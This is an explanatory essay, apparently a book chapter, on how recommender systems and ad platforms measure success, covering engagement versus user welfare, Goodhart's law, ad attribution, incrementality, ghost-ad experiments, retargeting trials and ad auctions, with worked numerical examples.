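Suppose the woman opens an app to watch videos about photography. At first she wants to be there. This phase lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and each of them leaves her better off by *v* − *W*. Then she has had enough. If the last video hooked her impulsive self, she watches another, and this continues until a video fails to hook her. The second phase lasts for *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, and each one costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Adding the two phases gives

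$$\text{engagement} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Engagement here means the number of videos she watches, and utility means her total benefit as her reflective self judges it. If the second formula gives a negative number, she expects to regret the visit and doesn't open the app, so engagement and utility are both zero.

The table shows what happens when the platform changes its videos, with *W* = 1 and invented values for the rest.

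| Videos on offer | *v* | *q* | *p* | Engagement | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tutorials | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Better tutorials | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Originals with some cliffhangers | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Originals with many cliffhangers | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Originals with even more cliffhangers | 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Better tutorials increase both a user's engagement with an app and the utility she gets from it. Cliffhangers also increase her engagement, but they reduce that utility until she suddenly quits. A platform that measures only the length of her visits records an improvement in both cases until then.

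If the platform can adjust only the moreishness, maximizing engagement reduces her utility to zero. As long as her utility from the visit is positive, a few more cliffhangers will lengthen it without driving her away. In this example, engagement peaks at *p* = 5/6, where she watches ten videos. She would also watch ten of the better tutorials, but those would give her a utility of 11.

A moreish video may also be a better one. Suppose *v* rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*. Her utility then increases from 5 at *p* = 0 to 6 at *p* = 0.5, and falls to 4.2 at *p* = 0.8. Engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 0.9, where her utility is again zero. So engagement is a good guide to her utility over only part of the range.

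Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if maximizing engagement leaves a user worse off than she could be, the most engaging content must be more moreish than the best content, or have more span but less value, or both. The second case can occur without any impulsive behaviour, for example when a long series of videos explains slowly what a short one could have covered. With value *v* = 1.4, span *q* = 0.9 and moreishness *p* = 0, she watches ten videos instead of five because it takes her that long to learn what she came for, and her utility is 4 instead of 5.

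They also show when engagement is safe to use. Suppose that no available content has a moreishness above α, and that the value of every item is within β of some typical value *v*₀. By maximizing engagement, the platform then costs the user at most

$$2\beta \times (\text{engagement with the best content}) + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

If α and β are both 0.05, *v*₀ is 2 and engagement is 5, the loss is at most about 0.6. The paper compares this kind of content to salad, and a platform that offers it can serve more automatically.

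The model makes the strong assumptions that users correctly predict how much they will enjoy a visit and that the mix of content doesn't change during it. It also treats the preferences people have on reflection as their real ones, which not everyone will accept. If someone enjoys an evening of silly videos and feels guilty about it the next day, it isn't obvious that the guilt is a better guide to what they want than the enjoyment was.

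### A click has no size

A click on a video you quite like counts the same as a click on one that changes your life. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows how much this can matter, even if nobody acts on impulse.

In their model, a system shows two items at each visit. Popular items have a typical utility of 1 for everybody. Niche items suit very few people. Suppose they have a utility of 99 for one person in 100 and −1 for the rest, which averages out at zero. The person picks whichever item appeals most at the time, or neither, and there is some randomness in these choices. With two popular items on the screen, the chance that the person picks one of them is

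$$\frac{2e^{1}}{1+2e^{1}} \approx 84\%$$

If the system replaces one popular item with a niche one, the share of visits that lead to a click falls to about 76% for 99 people in 100 and rises to nearly 100% for the niche fan. Overall engagement drops by a tenth, but the fan's utility rises from about 1.9 to 99, and average utility rises by 28%. Clicks barely reflect the fan's gain because nobody can click on more than 100% of visits.

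Besbes and colleagues prove that if niche fans are rare enough, a system that maximizes engagement will never show a niche item to anyone. They compare this with a method that starts by showing one item of each kind and stops showing niche items to people who don't choose them. The table gives the results in the limit where niche fans are extremely rare. The first column is the weight the platform gives the next visit relative to the current one.

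| Weight on the next visit | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform gives up almost no engagement, because it needs only a few visits to find out who the fans are. But if it optimizes only for engagement, it won't accept even that small loss.

The size of the gain depends largely on the model's assumptions. As fans become rarer, each of them is assumed to benefit more, so the total never shrinks. If niche items had a utility of 10 instead of 99 for that one person in 100, even a system that knew everyone's taste in advance would raise average utility by less than 5%. The model is therefore a strong argument where a rare match is very valuable, as with a book that leads someone to a career, but a much weaker one for products like camera bags.

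### How do companies choose the weights?

Most large systems add up several weighted predictions, as in the leaked TikTok formula, rather than relying on clicks alone. According to Milli and colleagues, employees choose the weights by testing different values on random groups of users, looking at surveys and using their judgement. They can test only a few combinations, because trying every one would take too many resources.

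When Facebook introduced emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry", it gave each five times the weight of a like. If nothing else counted, a post with 21 angry reactions would outrank one with 100 likes. The company's own research found that the high weight on anger led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. The weights also affected what people wrote. According to a leaked Facebook document, political parties in the EU felt that a change in the ranking had forced them to post more negative content.

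Milli and colleagues tested their formula on data about roughly 70 million web links shared on Facebook. For links with at least 100,000 views in a month of 2017, they calculated weights for the six reactions from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links. These weights produced more value for users than Facebook's, with less misinformation and more links to high-quality websites. Allowing for noise helped, since the weights also did better than those based on value-faithfulness alone.

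The study's measure of value is weak because it is itself a form of engagement. The study assumes that a "love" reaction showed that someone valued a link, and judges the other reactions by how closely they tracked it. The results on misinformation and website quality are more convincing because they come from fact-checkers and expert ratings.

### What do people say about their own feeds?

A more direct test is to show people the posts a system chose for them and ask whether they want them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test with 806 Twitter users in the United States, recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts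 the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet. The last column roughly converts each effect into the chance that a random tweet from the engagement ranking scores higher than a random recent one, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve.

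| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 | 52% |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 | 45% |
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 | 63% |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | 58% |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | 53% |

Sorting tweets by time involves no judgement about what anyone wants, yet the engagement ranking barely beat it overall and did worse on politics. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so it was a clear success by the company's usual measure.

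Even so, people might not love a feed built from their own ratings. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what participants said they wanted, the result was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The pool held only about 20 tweets per person, so it may have included few civil tweets from opponents. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

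Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment that compared a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed, and a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed the participants every week. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before. If people had wanted the extra toxic posts, their enjoyment should have fallen.

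In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants said they wanted high-quality news, but they often engaged with posts from unreliable sources in a mock feed. This gap appeared in 34 of the 38 people who met the study's other criteria. The researchers then interviewed 20 of those 34 and asked them to build a news feed for an imaginary person. The resulting feeds were of higher quality than one designed for engagement, and participants found them more satisfying. This is weak evidence about what they want for themselves, since it is easy to prescribe serious news for someone else.

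### Clicking without interest

Zou and colleagues call the woman's response to the page about the expensive mistake "tolerance", meaning that someone starts out curious, carries on for a while and ends up uninterested. In ordinary click records, this counts as a success.

Their two surveys had 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses, mostly from people who use a Chinese website for software developers. About 94% of respondents had hesitated over whether a recommendation interested them. After spending a long time on something that turned out not to interest them, 59% felt annoyed or thought they had wasted their time. 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform where this kept happening.

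People often say they will leave a platform and then stay, so the researchers looked at records from Taobao and the video app Kuaishou. On Taobao, people who clicked on many products in one week without buying or saving them were more likely to click less the following week. The drop may reflect frustration, but it may also be partly a statistical effect. Someone who usually clicks on 20 products and happens to click on 60 in one week will have clicked on many they didn't buy or save, and will probably return to about 20 the next week even if nothing annoyed them.

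The researchers' field test on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users is better evidence. The platform's ranking model had learned from every click as a yes, but in the test a click counted fully only if the person watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. A click followed by a shorter view counted as a no in two groups of 80,000 users, and as a weak yes in two other groups of the same size. Each test ran for seven days against a comparison group.

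| Treatment of a click with a short view | Change in users returning the next day | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|
| No, group 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| No, group 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak yes, group 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak yes, group 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The daily results vary widely, from −1.82% to +2.70% in group 3 alone, so no group is convincing by itself. But across all four groups, more users returned on 21 of the 28 days, which would be unlikely if the change had no effect. Time spent fell in three of the four groups, so a company that judged the new ranking by viewing time would have rejected it. Zou and colleagues think the ranking removed time that people didn't enjoy, which fits the model of the two selves.

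Returning the next day is also engagement, and people can return out of habit. The rule for short views can also undervalue long videos. Suppose someone happily watches 12 minutes of an hour-long lecture (20%) and then 10 seconds of a 15-second clip (67%). Their average is about 43%, so the lecture counts as tolerance and the clip as real interest.

### Is behaviour more honest than a survey?

Many engineers would object that people lie in surveys, or at least flatter themselves. For example, people say they want documentaries and then watch comedies. On this view, a company has no reason to believe what people say over what they do.

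Behaviour is sometimes better evidence of what people want than what they say. If someone pays $300 for a camera after a week of comparing models, the purchase is better evidence than a survey answer, because spending money makes people think. Behaviour is also more reliable on subjects that embarrass people, and it can be better evidence of satisfaction than a rating. Among Asta's users, those who clicked on links were more likely to come back than those who gave a thumbs-up. Reports that an AI model judged to be high quality also got more clicks than poor ones, at 5.5% against 3.8%.

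The objection is weaker for feeds. A tap takes less than a second, so it doesn't prove that anyone thought about it. The Twitter audit also asked people about particular tweets they had just read, not about their ideals. If they had been trying to look good, they probably wouldn't have favoured tweets that left out their political opponents.

Clicks and survey answers often agree. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) found a strong correlation between people's answers about videos and their behaviour towards them, but notes that behaviour alone can't establish how satisfied someone is. If people watch one video for 40 seconds and another for 30, the first may be the better of two good videos or the less boring of two bad ones. Even if a company has far too few survey answers to replace clicks, it can use them to check whether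 clicks are a good guide to what people want.

### Goodhart's law

Clicks can correlate strongly with quality and still be a poor way to choose posts, because a recommender system shows people the posts with the highest scores, not average ones. Suppose a site has 9,900 ordinary posts, on which between 1% and 10% of viewers click, and better posts get more clicks. It also has 100 posts with misleading titles, and 12% of viewers click on those. Clicks are a good guide to quality across all 10,000 posts, but if the site ranks posts by clicks, the misleading ones take the top 100 places.

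This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In the example, this happened without anyone cheating, because the ranking selected the posts whose clicks were most misleading.

Clicks become an even worse measure once writers know how the ranking works. Suppose a system ranks camera reviews by click rate, and a careful review gets clicks from 5% of viewers while a thin one gets them from 3%. A misleading title would add four percentage points to either. The careful review ranks first while both titles are honest, but a misleading title lifts the thin review to 7% and into first place. The careful reviewer can regain first place, with 9%, by using an equally misleading title.

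Milli and colleagues reach the same outcome in their model of two competing producers. If misleading people is equally hard for both producers, they put the same effort into it, and the ranking ends up as it would have been without any. In the model, this leaves the user no worse off, because the user's benefit depends only on whether the better item ranks first. Real readers would also have to deal with two misleading titles. And if the careful reviewer refuses to mislead people, the thin review stays at the top.

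YouTube responded to misleading titles by relying less on views and more on likes and dislikes, which are harder to get with a title alone. But a company can also turn likes into a target, and video makers can ask viewers for them.

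## Did the ad cause the sale it is credited with?

An advertiser wants sales it would not have made without the ad, so even a purchase is a proxy objective. A system trained to find likely buyers will find many people who were going to buy anyway. A purchase still seems a much better objective than a click or a like, because people rarely spend $100 on a camera bag by accident or because of a misleading title alone.

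Suppose the woman with the camera sees a video ad for a bag on Monday and decides she wants it. On Wednesday she looks at it in the maker's online shop, and on Thursday she sees a retargeting ad for it on a news site. On Friday she searches Google for the maker's name, clicks the ad at the top of the results and buys the bag. Which of the three ads caused the sale?

Companies answer this with attribution, a rule for assigning credit for a conversion to an ad. Under last-touch attribution, the last ad before the purchase gets all the credit. Here the search ad gets it and the video ad gets none, although the woman had made up her mind on Monday and could have clicked on the ordinary link just below the search ad.

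This rule rewards ads for coming late. An ad network can show an ad to 100 people who already have the bag in their baskets and get credit for every sale that follows, without having caused any. Another network might persuade ten people who had never heard of the bag to buy it, but get no credit because they all clicked on a search ad afterwards. A network can end up targeting people who were already likely to buy without anyone planning it, because a model trained on credited sales will learn that a recent visit to the product page predicts a credited sale, and will favour recent visitors.

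The choice of rule can greatly change how many sales an ad is credited with. Lambrecht and Tucker (2013), in *When Does Retargeting Work?*, studied a travel company's ads to 77,937 people who had looked at hotels on its website. Within 21 days, 10% of them bought something, but people clicked on fewer than one in 10,000 of the company's ads, or about 30 of the roughly 310,000 retargeted ads in the study. If only sales that followed a click counted, the ads would be credited with at most 30 sales, but if every purchase by someone who saw an ad counted, they could be credited with nearly 7,800.

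Multi-touch attribution divides the credit among several ads, for instance a third each to the video, the retargeting ad and the search ad. This credits the video more fairly, but the three shares still add up to a whole sale, even if the woman would have bought the bag without seeing any of the ads. An advertiser would need to know what effect the ad had. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) defines that effect as the difference in what a customer buys between two worlds that are identical except that the customer sees the ad in only one of them. But nobody can observe the same customer in both worlds.

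### A decided shopper and an undecided one

The difference between the two worlds is called incrementality. For one person and one ad, it is

$$\text{incrementality} = P(\text{buy with ad}) - P(\text{buy without ad})$$

Suppose a company advertises its camera bag to 1,000 shoppers who already have the bag in their baskets and 1,000 who own a camera but haven't thought about bags. The ad raises each shopper's chance of buying the bag from 20% to 20.1% in the first group and from 1% to 2% in the second. The company pays the platform $5 for every buyer who saw the ad.

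| | Decided shoppers | Undecided shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying without the ad | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of buying with the ad | 20.1% | 2% |
| Incrementality | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| Credited sales per 1,000 people | 201 | 20 |
| Sales the ad caused | 1 | 10 |
| Cost to the bag maker | $1,005 | $100 |
| Cost per extra sale | $1,005 | $10 |

If an auction multiplies the bid by the predicted probability of a sale, the bag ad scores about $1 for the decided shopper and 10 cents for the undecided one. It will therefore beat most rival ads for a space on the decided shopper's screen and lose to many of them on the undecided shopper's. Both predictions are exactly right, yet the ad raises the undecided shopper's probability of buying by ten times as much. To rank the undecided shopper first, the system would have to predict each shopper's probability of buying with the ad and without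 it, and subtract one from the other.

A small difference is hard to measure. For the gain to be twice the typical random error, a trial would need about 1,200 undecided shoppers who see the ad and 1,200 who don't. For decided shoppers, it would need about 1.3 million in each group. A company can learn who is going to buy from its ordinary sales records, but it needs far more data, of a different kind, to learn whom an ad will persuade.

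### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Recommendations raise the same problem. Suppose someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a recommended hat. Amazon's records show that the click came from the recommendation, but people who need gloves often need hats, so the shopper might have searched for one anyway. Item-to-item filtering makes this especially likely because it links products that the same people already buy.

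Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, estimated how many such clicks Amazon's recommendations caused. Their data covered 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages between September 2013 and May 2014, made by 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their browsing history. They couldn't switch the recommendations off, so they looked for sudden jumps in the popularity of individual products.

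Suppose the gloves page normally gets 100 visitors a day, and 12 of them click on a hat recommended there. Then a television presenter mentions the gloves, and the page gets 1,000 visitors, of whom 39 click on the hat. The number of people who reach the hat by searching for it stays the same, so the programme hasn't made hats more popular. The 900 extra visitors make 27 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. If the recommendation causes clicks at the same rate on a normal day, it accounts for only three of the 12. The other nine come from people who would probably have found a hat without it.

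When the writer George Saunders appeared on television to promote a new book, some viewers may have become interested in his older books too, and would have looked for them even if Amazon had recommended nothing. Sharma and colleagues therefore discarded a jump in a product's traffic if direct visits, such as those from searches, to any of the recommended products varied too much.

A product's traffic rose at least fivefold in a day on 4,774 occasions, and about 90% of these passed this check. The recommendations caused clicks at a rate of about 3%, and at least 75% of the product visits that normally came through them would probably have happened without them.

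The estimate covers page views, not purchases, and only the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought", which was the same for every visitor. Recommendations based on a person's own history might do better. E-books were overrepresented among the sudden jumps, and the check on direct visits tended to select less interesting recommendations, which lowers the estimate. But if Amazon removed every recommendation, people would get used to searching and find more of the products themselves, so the true effect of the whole system could be even smaller.

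About 30% of visits to Amazon product pages came through recommendations of some kind, so if a quarter of those visits would not have happened otherwise, recommendations caused about 8% of the traffic. Sharma and colleagues compare this estimate with a similar result from a 2012 trial on a Latin American shopping site. The site showed recommendations to a random selection of the trial's 600,000 participants for a month, which raised page views per user by 5–9%.

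The nine hat clicks had some value because the recommendation saved each of those people a search. But a shop that values its recommender by counting clicks will overestimate its worth, putting it at about four times the true figure.

Search ads can have even less effect. If you type "eBay running shoes" into a search engine, eBay's ad may appear directly above an ordinary link to eBay. You were already going to eBay, so the ad only changes which link you click and whether eBay pays for the click. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports large field experiments at eBay that found no measurable short-term benefit from ads on searches that included the company's name. On other searches, the ads did influence new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers who would have bought anyway, so the average return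 was negative. Estimates made without experiments had put the returns from search ads many times higher, because people who click on them tend to be planning to buy already.

An analyst can try to correct for this by comparing people who saw an ad with people of the same age, location and shopping history who did not. However, a platform chooses its audience using signals the analyst may not have, such as what someone looked at five minutes ago. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon et al., 2019) checked such methods against large experiments at Facebook and found that they often missed the true effect by a wide margin.

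### How ghost ads work

An experiment needs a control group of people who do not see the ad, but choosing whom to compare is difficult. Suppose an ad network randomly divides two million people into two equal groups and lets the bag maker advertise to only one. Most people in that group never see the ad, because they don't visit the right websites or because another advertiser wins the auction. Say the ad reaches 30,000 people and raises their chance of buying from 2% to 2.4%, which makes 120 extra sales. If the other 970,000 buy at a rate of 1%, the totals are about 10,420 sales in the group with the ad and 10,300 in the control group. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 143, so comparing the totals could not reliably detect the ad's effect.

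A much better comparison includes only the 30,000 people who saw the ad and the 30,000 in the control group who would have seen it. The first group made 720 purchases and the second made 600, a difference of 120, whereas chance alone would typically produce a difference of only 36. To make this comparison, the advertiser just has to identify those people in the control group.

The traditional solution is to buy the same ad space for the control group and fill it with a charity's ad. This is expensive, and it fails on modern platforms because they choose an audience to suit each ad. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) describes a hypothetical test in which one group gets ads for expensive women's shoes and the other gets ads for a charity that rescues sea turtles. The software learns to show the shoe ads to people who visit fashion sites and the charity ads to people who visit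 nature sites. Comparing the two audiences' purchases then mainly measures how much more fashion lovers spend on shoes.

With ghost ads, the control group doesn't see the shoe company's ad. For each person in that group, the platform runs its auction as if the company were taking part. If the shoe ad would have won, the platform records a "ghost ad" and shows the person the ad that wins without it. This might be a rival's ad, which makes the comparison more realistic, because rivals would take the space if the shoe company stopped advertising.

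Google had to change the method slightly because websites can reject the ad it picks, and it can't always predict when they will. It first runs a simulated auction for both groups, then compares the people in each group for whom the shoe ad wins, whether or not the ad appears. Johnson and colleagues count purchases from each person's first simulated win onwards. Later ads can't be used for the comparison, since someone who visits the shop because of the first ad will get more of them, while the matching person in the control group will not.

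Meta's "lift tests" work in a similar way. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains that when the tested ad is about to appear to someone in the control group, the system shows the next-best ad in the auction instead. The result applies only to the people the campaign reached. If Meta's software shows the bag ad almost entirely to people who have already decided to buy the bag, the test will correctly find a tiny effect, even though the same ad might work well on other people.

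An experiment can also find sales that attribution misses. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that people who don't get an ad buy less of the product in total, counting every place it is sold. If the woman sees the bag online and buys it at a department store, the maker can include that purchase, provided it can get the store's sales figures.

### Does retargeting work?

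Retargeting deliberately picks people who are already interested, which gives sceptics a strong argument. Lambrecht and Tucker quote a claim by Criteo, which sells retargeting, that personalized retargeted ads are six times as effective as standard banners. But in the travel company's data, people who had looked at a hotel on its site were more likely to buy than the rest of its ads' audience. The retargeted ads could therefore look very effective even if they caused no sales.

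Even so, retargeting raised sales in the trial that Johnson and colleagues used to test ghost ads. An online retailer of clothing and sporting goods advertised for two weeks in winter 2014 to people who had visited its site in the past 30 days. The trial compared 396,793 people who could see the ads with 169,584 for whom Google recorded only ghost ads. The ads brought 26.6% more people back to the site and raised the number of purchases by 12.0% and the value of sales by 10.8%.

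The 12% is also evidence for the sceptics. It means that of every 112 purchases by people who got the ads, 100 would have happened anyway. The campaign cost $30,500 and brought in $109,693 of extra sales, so it paid for itself within the two weeks only if the retailer keeps more than about 28 cents of each dollar as profit before advertising. (The true effect was probably somewhat larger, because the trial missed people who saw the ad on one device and bought on another.)

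*The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) analysed 432 experiments on Google's display network, averaging four million people each. The median campaign raised site visits by 17% and conversions by 8%. The campaigns were of many kinds, so the figures don't isolate the effect of retargeting, but they suggest that extra visits are easier to get than extra sales.

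The difference matters for the best-known trial of how often and how soon to show retargeted ads. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Effects of Retargeted Advertising* (Sahni, Narayanan and Kalyanam, 2019), an online seller of home-improvement products randomly varied its retargeting for four weeks. Some of the more than 230,000 visitors got no ads, while others got up to 15 a day (Malhotra, 2019, *With "Retargeted" Advertising, Sooner Is Better Than Later*). The ads brought 14.6% more people back to the site. A third of the effect of the first week's ads came on the first day, and half came within two days. Ads in the second week worked better on people who had already been shown some in the first.

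According to Malhotra, the researchers' explanation for why people would need a reminder on the day of their visit is that the ads help defend against competitors. Someone who leaves the shop's site without buying will soon see ads from its competitors, and each retargeting ad takes up a space that a competitor could have used. If so, some of the advertiser's gain comes from other shops' lost sales, and the shopper may be no more interested in buying tiles than before.

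Purchases can respond quite differently. In *The Double-Edged Effects of E-Commerce Cart Retargeting*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2021) tested reminders to people who had left a product in their basket at a Japanese fashion retailer without paying. The retailer sent each reminder after one of eight delays, from half an hour to three days. Each delay had its own control group of people who had left their baskets for equally long and got no reminder. The email trial had 33,234 customers, and the table gives the share who bought something within a month.

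| Delay | With reminder | Without reminder | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 13.1% | 15.2% | −2.1 |
| 1 hour | 13.4% | 16.7% | −3.3 |
| 3 hours | 12.6% | 14.3% | −1.7 |
| 6 hours | 11.2% | 10.4% | +0.8 |
| 9 hours | 11.7% | 9.7% | +2.0 |
| 24 hours | 8.3% | 6.0% | +2.3 |
| 72 hours | 4.8% | 1.8% | +3.0 |

A retailer that looked only at the people it had emailed would send every reminder within an hour, when the most recipients go on to buy. Yet those emails reduced purchases by 21 to 33 per 1,000 people. The email after three days had the lowest purchase rate and caused the most extra sales, 30 per 1,000. By then, most of the people who were going to buy on their own had done so, and the retailer was writing to the undecided. (The differences at three, six and nine hours are small enough to be chance.)

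Li and colleagues think that early reminders annoy people who haven't forgotten anything. The retailer sent no messages between 10 p.m. and 9 a.m., which could have made the groups slightly unequal, but the pattern held among people who had abandoned their baskets in the morning. A trial on the messaging app Line found similar differences, but it had fewer people, so the early losses were less certain. Early text messages from a Chinese seller of baby products also backfired.

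This need not contradict the home-improvement trial, where the earliest ads had the largest effect. A banner on a news site is easier to ignore than a personal message half an hour after you leave a shop, and "early" meant the first day in one trial and the first hour in the other. The trials also measured different outcomes, and people can return to a site because of an ad without buying anything.

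The ad's content also matters. At the travel company, Lambrecht and Tucker compared a generic ad, which showed a beach and the company's logo, with a "dynamic" ad, which showed a hotel the person had looked at and three similar ones. The company randomly chose which kind each person saw on a given day. On average, people were less likely to buy on days when they saw the dynamic ad.

The dynamic ads no longer did worse once people had visited a travel review site. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that people start with a broad idea, such as a relaxing holiday, which a picture of a beach matches better than a particular hotel does. By the time they read reviews, they are comparing pools and locations, so a specific hotel becomes relevant. Another possible reason is that the early ads often showed hotels that people had already rejected. This can't be checked because the company kept no record of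 which hotel each ad displayed.

Visits to review sites weren't random either, so people who made them may have differed in other ways, although the result held when Lambrecht and Tucker looked only at people who visited one at some point. More importantly, the trial had no group without retargeted ads, so while it shows which kind of ad did better, both kinds may have caused very few sales.

More recently, the American Marketing Association's *Ad Retargeting is Overrated* described a study suggesting that the industry may overestimate the value of retargeting. The study, conducted with an online mattress company, covered $5.7 million of advertising on Google and Facebook.

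### Paying for extra sales

Platforms have begun to let advertisers aim for incremental sales directly. In April 2025, Meta introduced a setting called Incremental Attribution, which tries to count only the conversions that its ads caused (Lee, *Incremental Attribution on Meta*). Advertisers can switch it on without a control group of their own. Meta trained the setting's model on data from thousands of past campaigns (AdExchanger, *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*). The setting also affects who sees the ads, since the attribution model an advertiser picks guides delivery as well as reporting (Briefly, *Meta Shares More Info on its Incremental Attribution Tracking*).

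Suppose the bag maker turns the setting on, and Meta moves the ads from 1,000 decided shoppers to 1,000 undecided ones. If the model's estimates are accurate, the ads now cause 10 sales instead of one, but the sales in the bag maker's report fall from 201 to 10. A marketing manager who has always judged campaigns by that report may well turn the setting off again.

The estimates could also be wrong. If the model overestimates how persuadable recent visitors are, it will show them more ads and credit those ads with sales they didn't cause. The bag maker can check by running its own lift test. Lee, who works for the marketing-software company WorkMagic, adds that Meta still can't count sales it has no record of.

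Other systems use regular experiments to correct the daily figures. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) describes one that does this separately for each advertising channel. In a simple version, if a channel gets credit for 1,000 sales during an experiment but comparison with a control group shows that only 300 were extra, the company would count 30% of the channel's credited sales until the next experiment. The system also corrects for purchases that an ad only brings forward. If an ad leads the woman to buy her bag on Friday instead of the following Tuesday, a test that ends on Sunday counts an extra sale, but one that runs another week counts none.

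*Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* proposes building an experiment into every campaign. A company would randomly leave some people off each list it sends to an ad platform. As the results accumulate, a model could learn to predict how much an ad will change a particular person's chance of buying. This would extend earlier work by Gordon and colleagues on predicting the effects of whole campaigns. Control groups do lose some sales, as advertisers often object, but the bag maker would lose only about one sale by withholding its ad from 100 of the 1,000 undecided shoppers.

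## When does showing an irrelevant ad pay?

When an ad persuades nobody, the advertiser wastes its money but the platform keeps the fee. A platform therefore has less reason than an advertiser to care whether an ad is relevant, and its auction can favour an irrelevant one.

Suppose the woman with the camera searches a large online shop for a camera strap, and three advertisers want the space at the top of the results. Each pays only if she clicks, so the shop multiplies each bid by her predicted chance of clicking.

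| Ad | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Value per showing | Value per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | $2.00 | 0.4% | $0.008 | $8 |
| Camera strap | $0.30 | 2% | $0.006 | $6 |
| Tripod | $0.50 | 0.6% | $0.003 | $3 |

The drone ad wins because, although the shopper is five times as likely to click on the strap, the drone seller bids nearly seven times as much, perhaps because one drone earns as much profit as dozens of straps. Of every 1,000 people who see the drone ad after searching for a strap, 996 don't click. The drone seller pays nothing for those 996 showings, and the formula leaves out any loss they might cause the shop.

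The payment rule gives the shop another reason to keep the drone ad. In the usual kind of ad auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the next ad, so the drone seller pays $1.50 per click, or $6 per 1,000 showings. If the shop barred drones from searches for straps, the more relevant strap ad would win, but it would pay only the $3 per 1,000 showings needed to beat the tripod ad, halving the shop's income from the space.

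An irrelevant ad can raise that income even if it loses the auction. If the drone seller bid $1.25, its ad would be worth $5 per 1,000 showings. The strap maker would still win, but would pay $5 instead of $3.

Amazon said in an August 2026 statement that its own auction puts relevance first. By its account, hundreds of thousands of ads may compete for a single search. Its software removes the less relevant ones until fewer than a thousand remain, then ranks those by a mixture of relevance and bid. In 2024, about 92% of the winning ads in its main format, Sponsored Products, did not have the highest bid.

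That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If a mattress company joined the example with a bid of $5 and a 0.1% chance of a click, its ad would be worth $5 per 1,000 showings. The highest bidder would lose, so the auction would count towards the 92%, but the drone would still win. Amazon also estimates that shoppers are 58% more likely to see ads for products they would consider than if it ranked ads by bid alone. But ranking by bid alone would put the mattress at the top of a search for camera straps, so almost any use of relevance would improve on it.

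Amazon says it has gradually given relevance more weight, which bears more directly on this case. If the shop raised the chance of a click to the power 1.5 before multiplying it by the bid, the strap would easily outrank the drone. Any power above about 1.18 would be enough. Amazon's description includes no formula, so outsiders can't tell how much weight it has added.

### When the good ads run out

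An auction picks the best ads available, but sometimes even those are poor. For example, few advertisers bid on a rare search, the platform may know almost nothing about a new visitor, and advertisers with suitable products may have spent their budgets for the day.

Suppose a page has six spaces for ads, and the six best ads are worth $12, $8, $3, $0.60, $0.20 and $0.05 per 1,000 showings. The first three are for straps, and the shopper has no use for the other products. If an unsold space earns nothing, the shop should sell all six. Selling the last three doubles the number of ads but raises revenue by less than 4%. Adding spaces to a page has the same effect as losing advertisers, because each new space goes to an ad worth less than the ones already shown.

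A minimum price doesn't reliably keep poor ads out. Amazon sets a minimum, called a hard reserve, that a bid must exceed to enter an auction. In the first example, a minimum of $0.40 per click would exclude the strap and admit the drone. Google's thresholds are better suited to keeping poor ads out because they account for an ad's quality as well as its bid.

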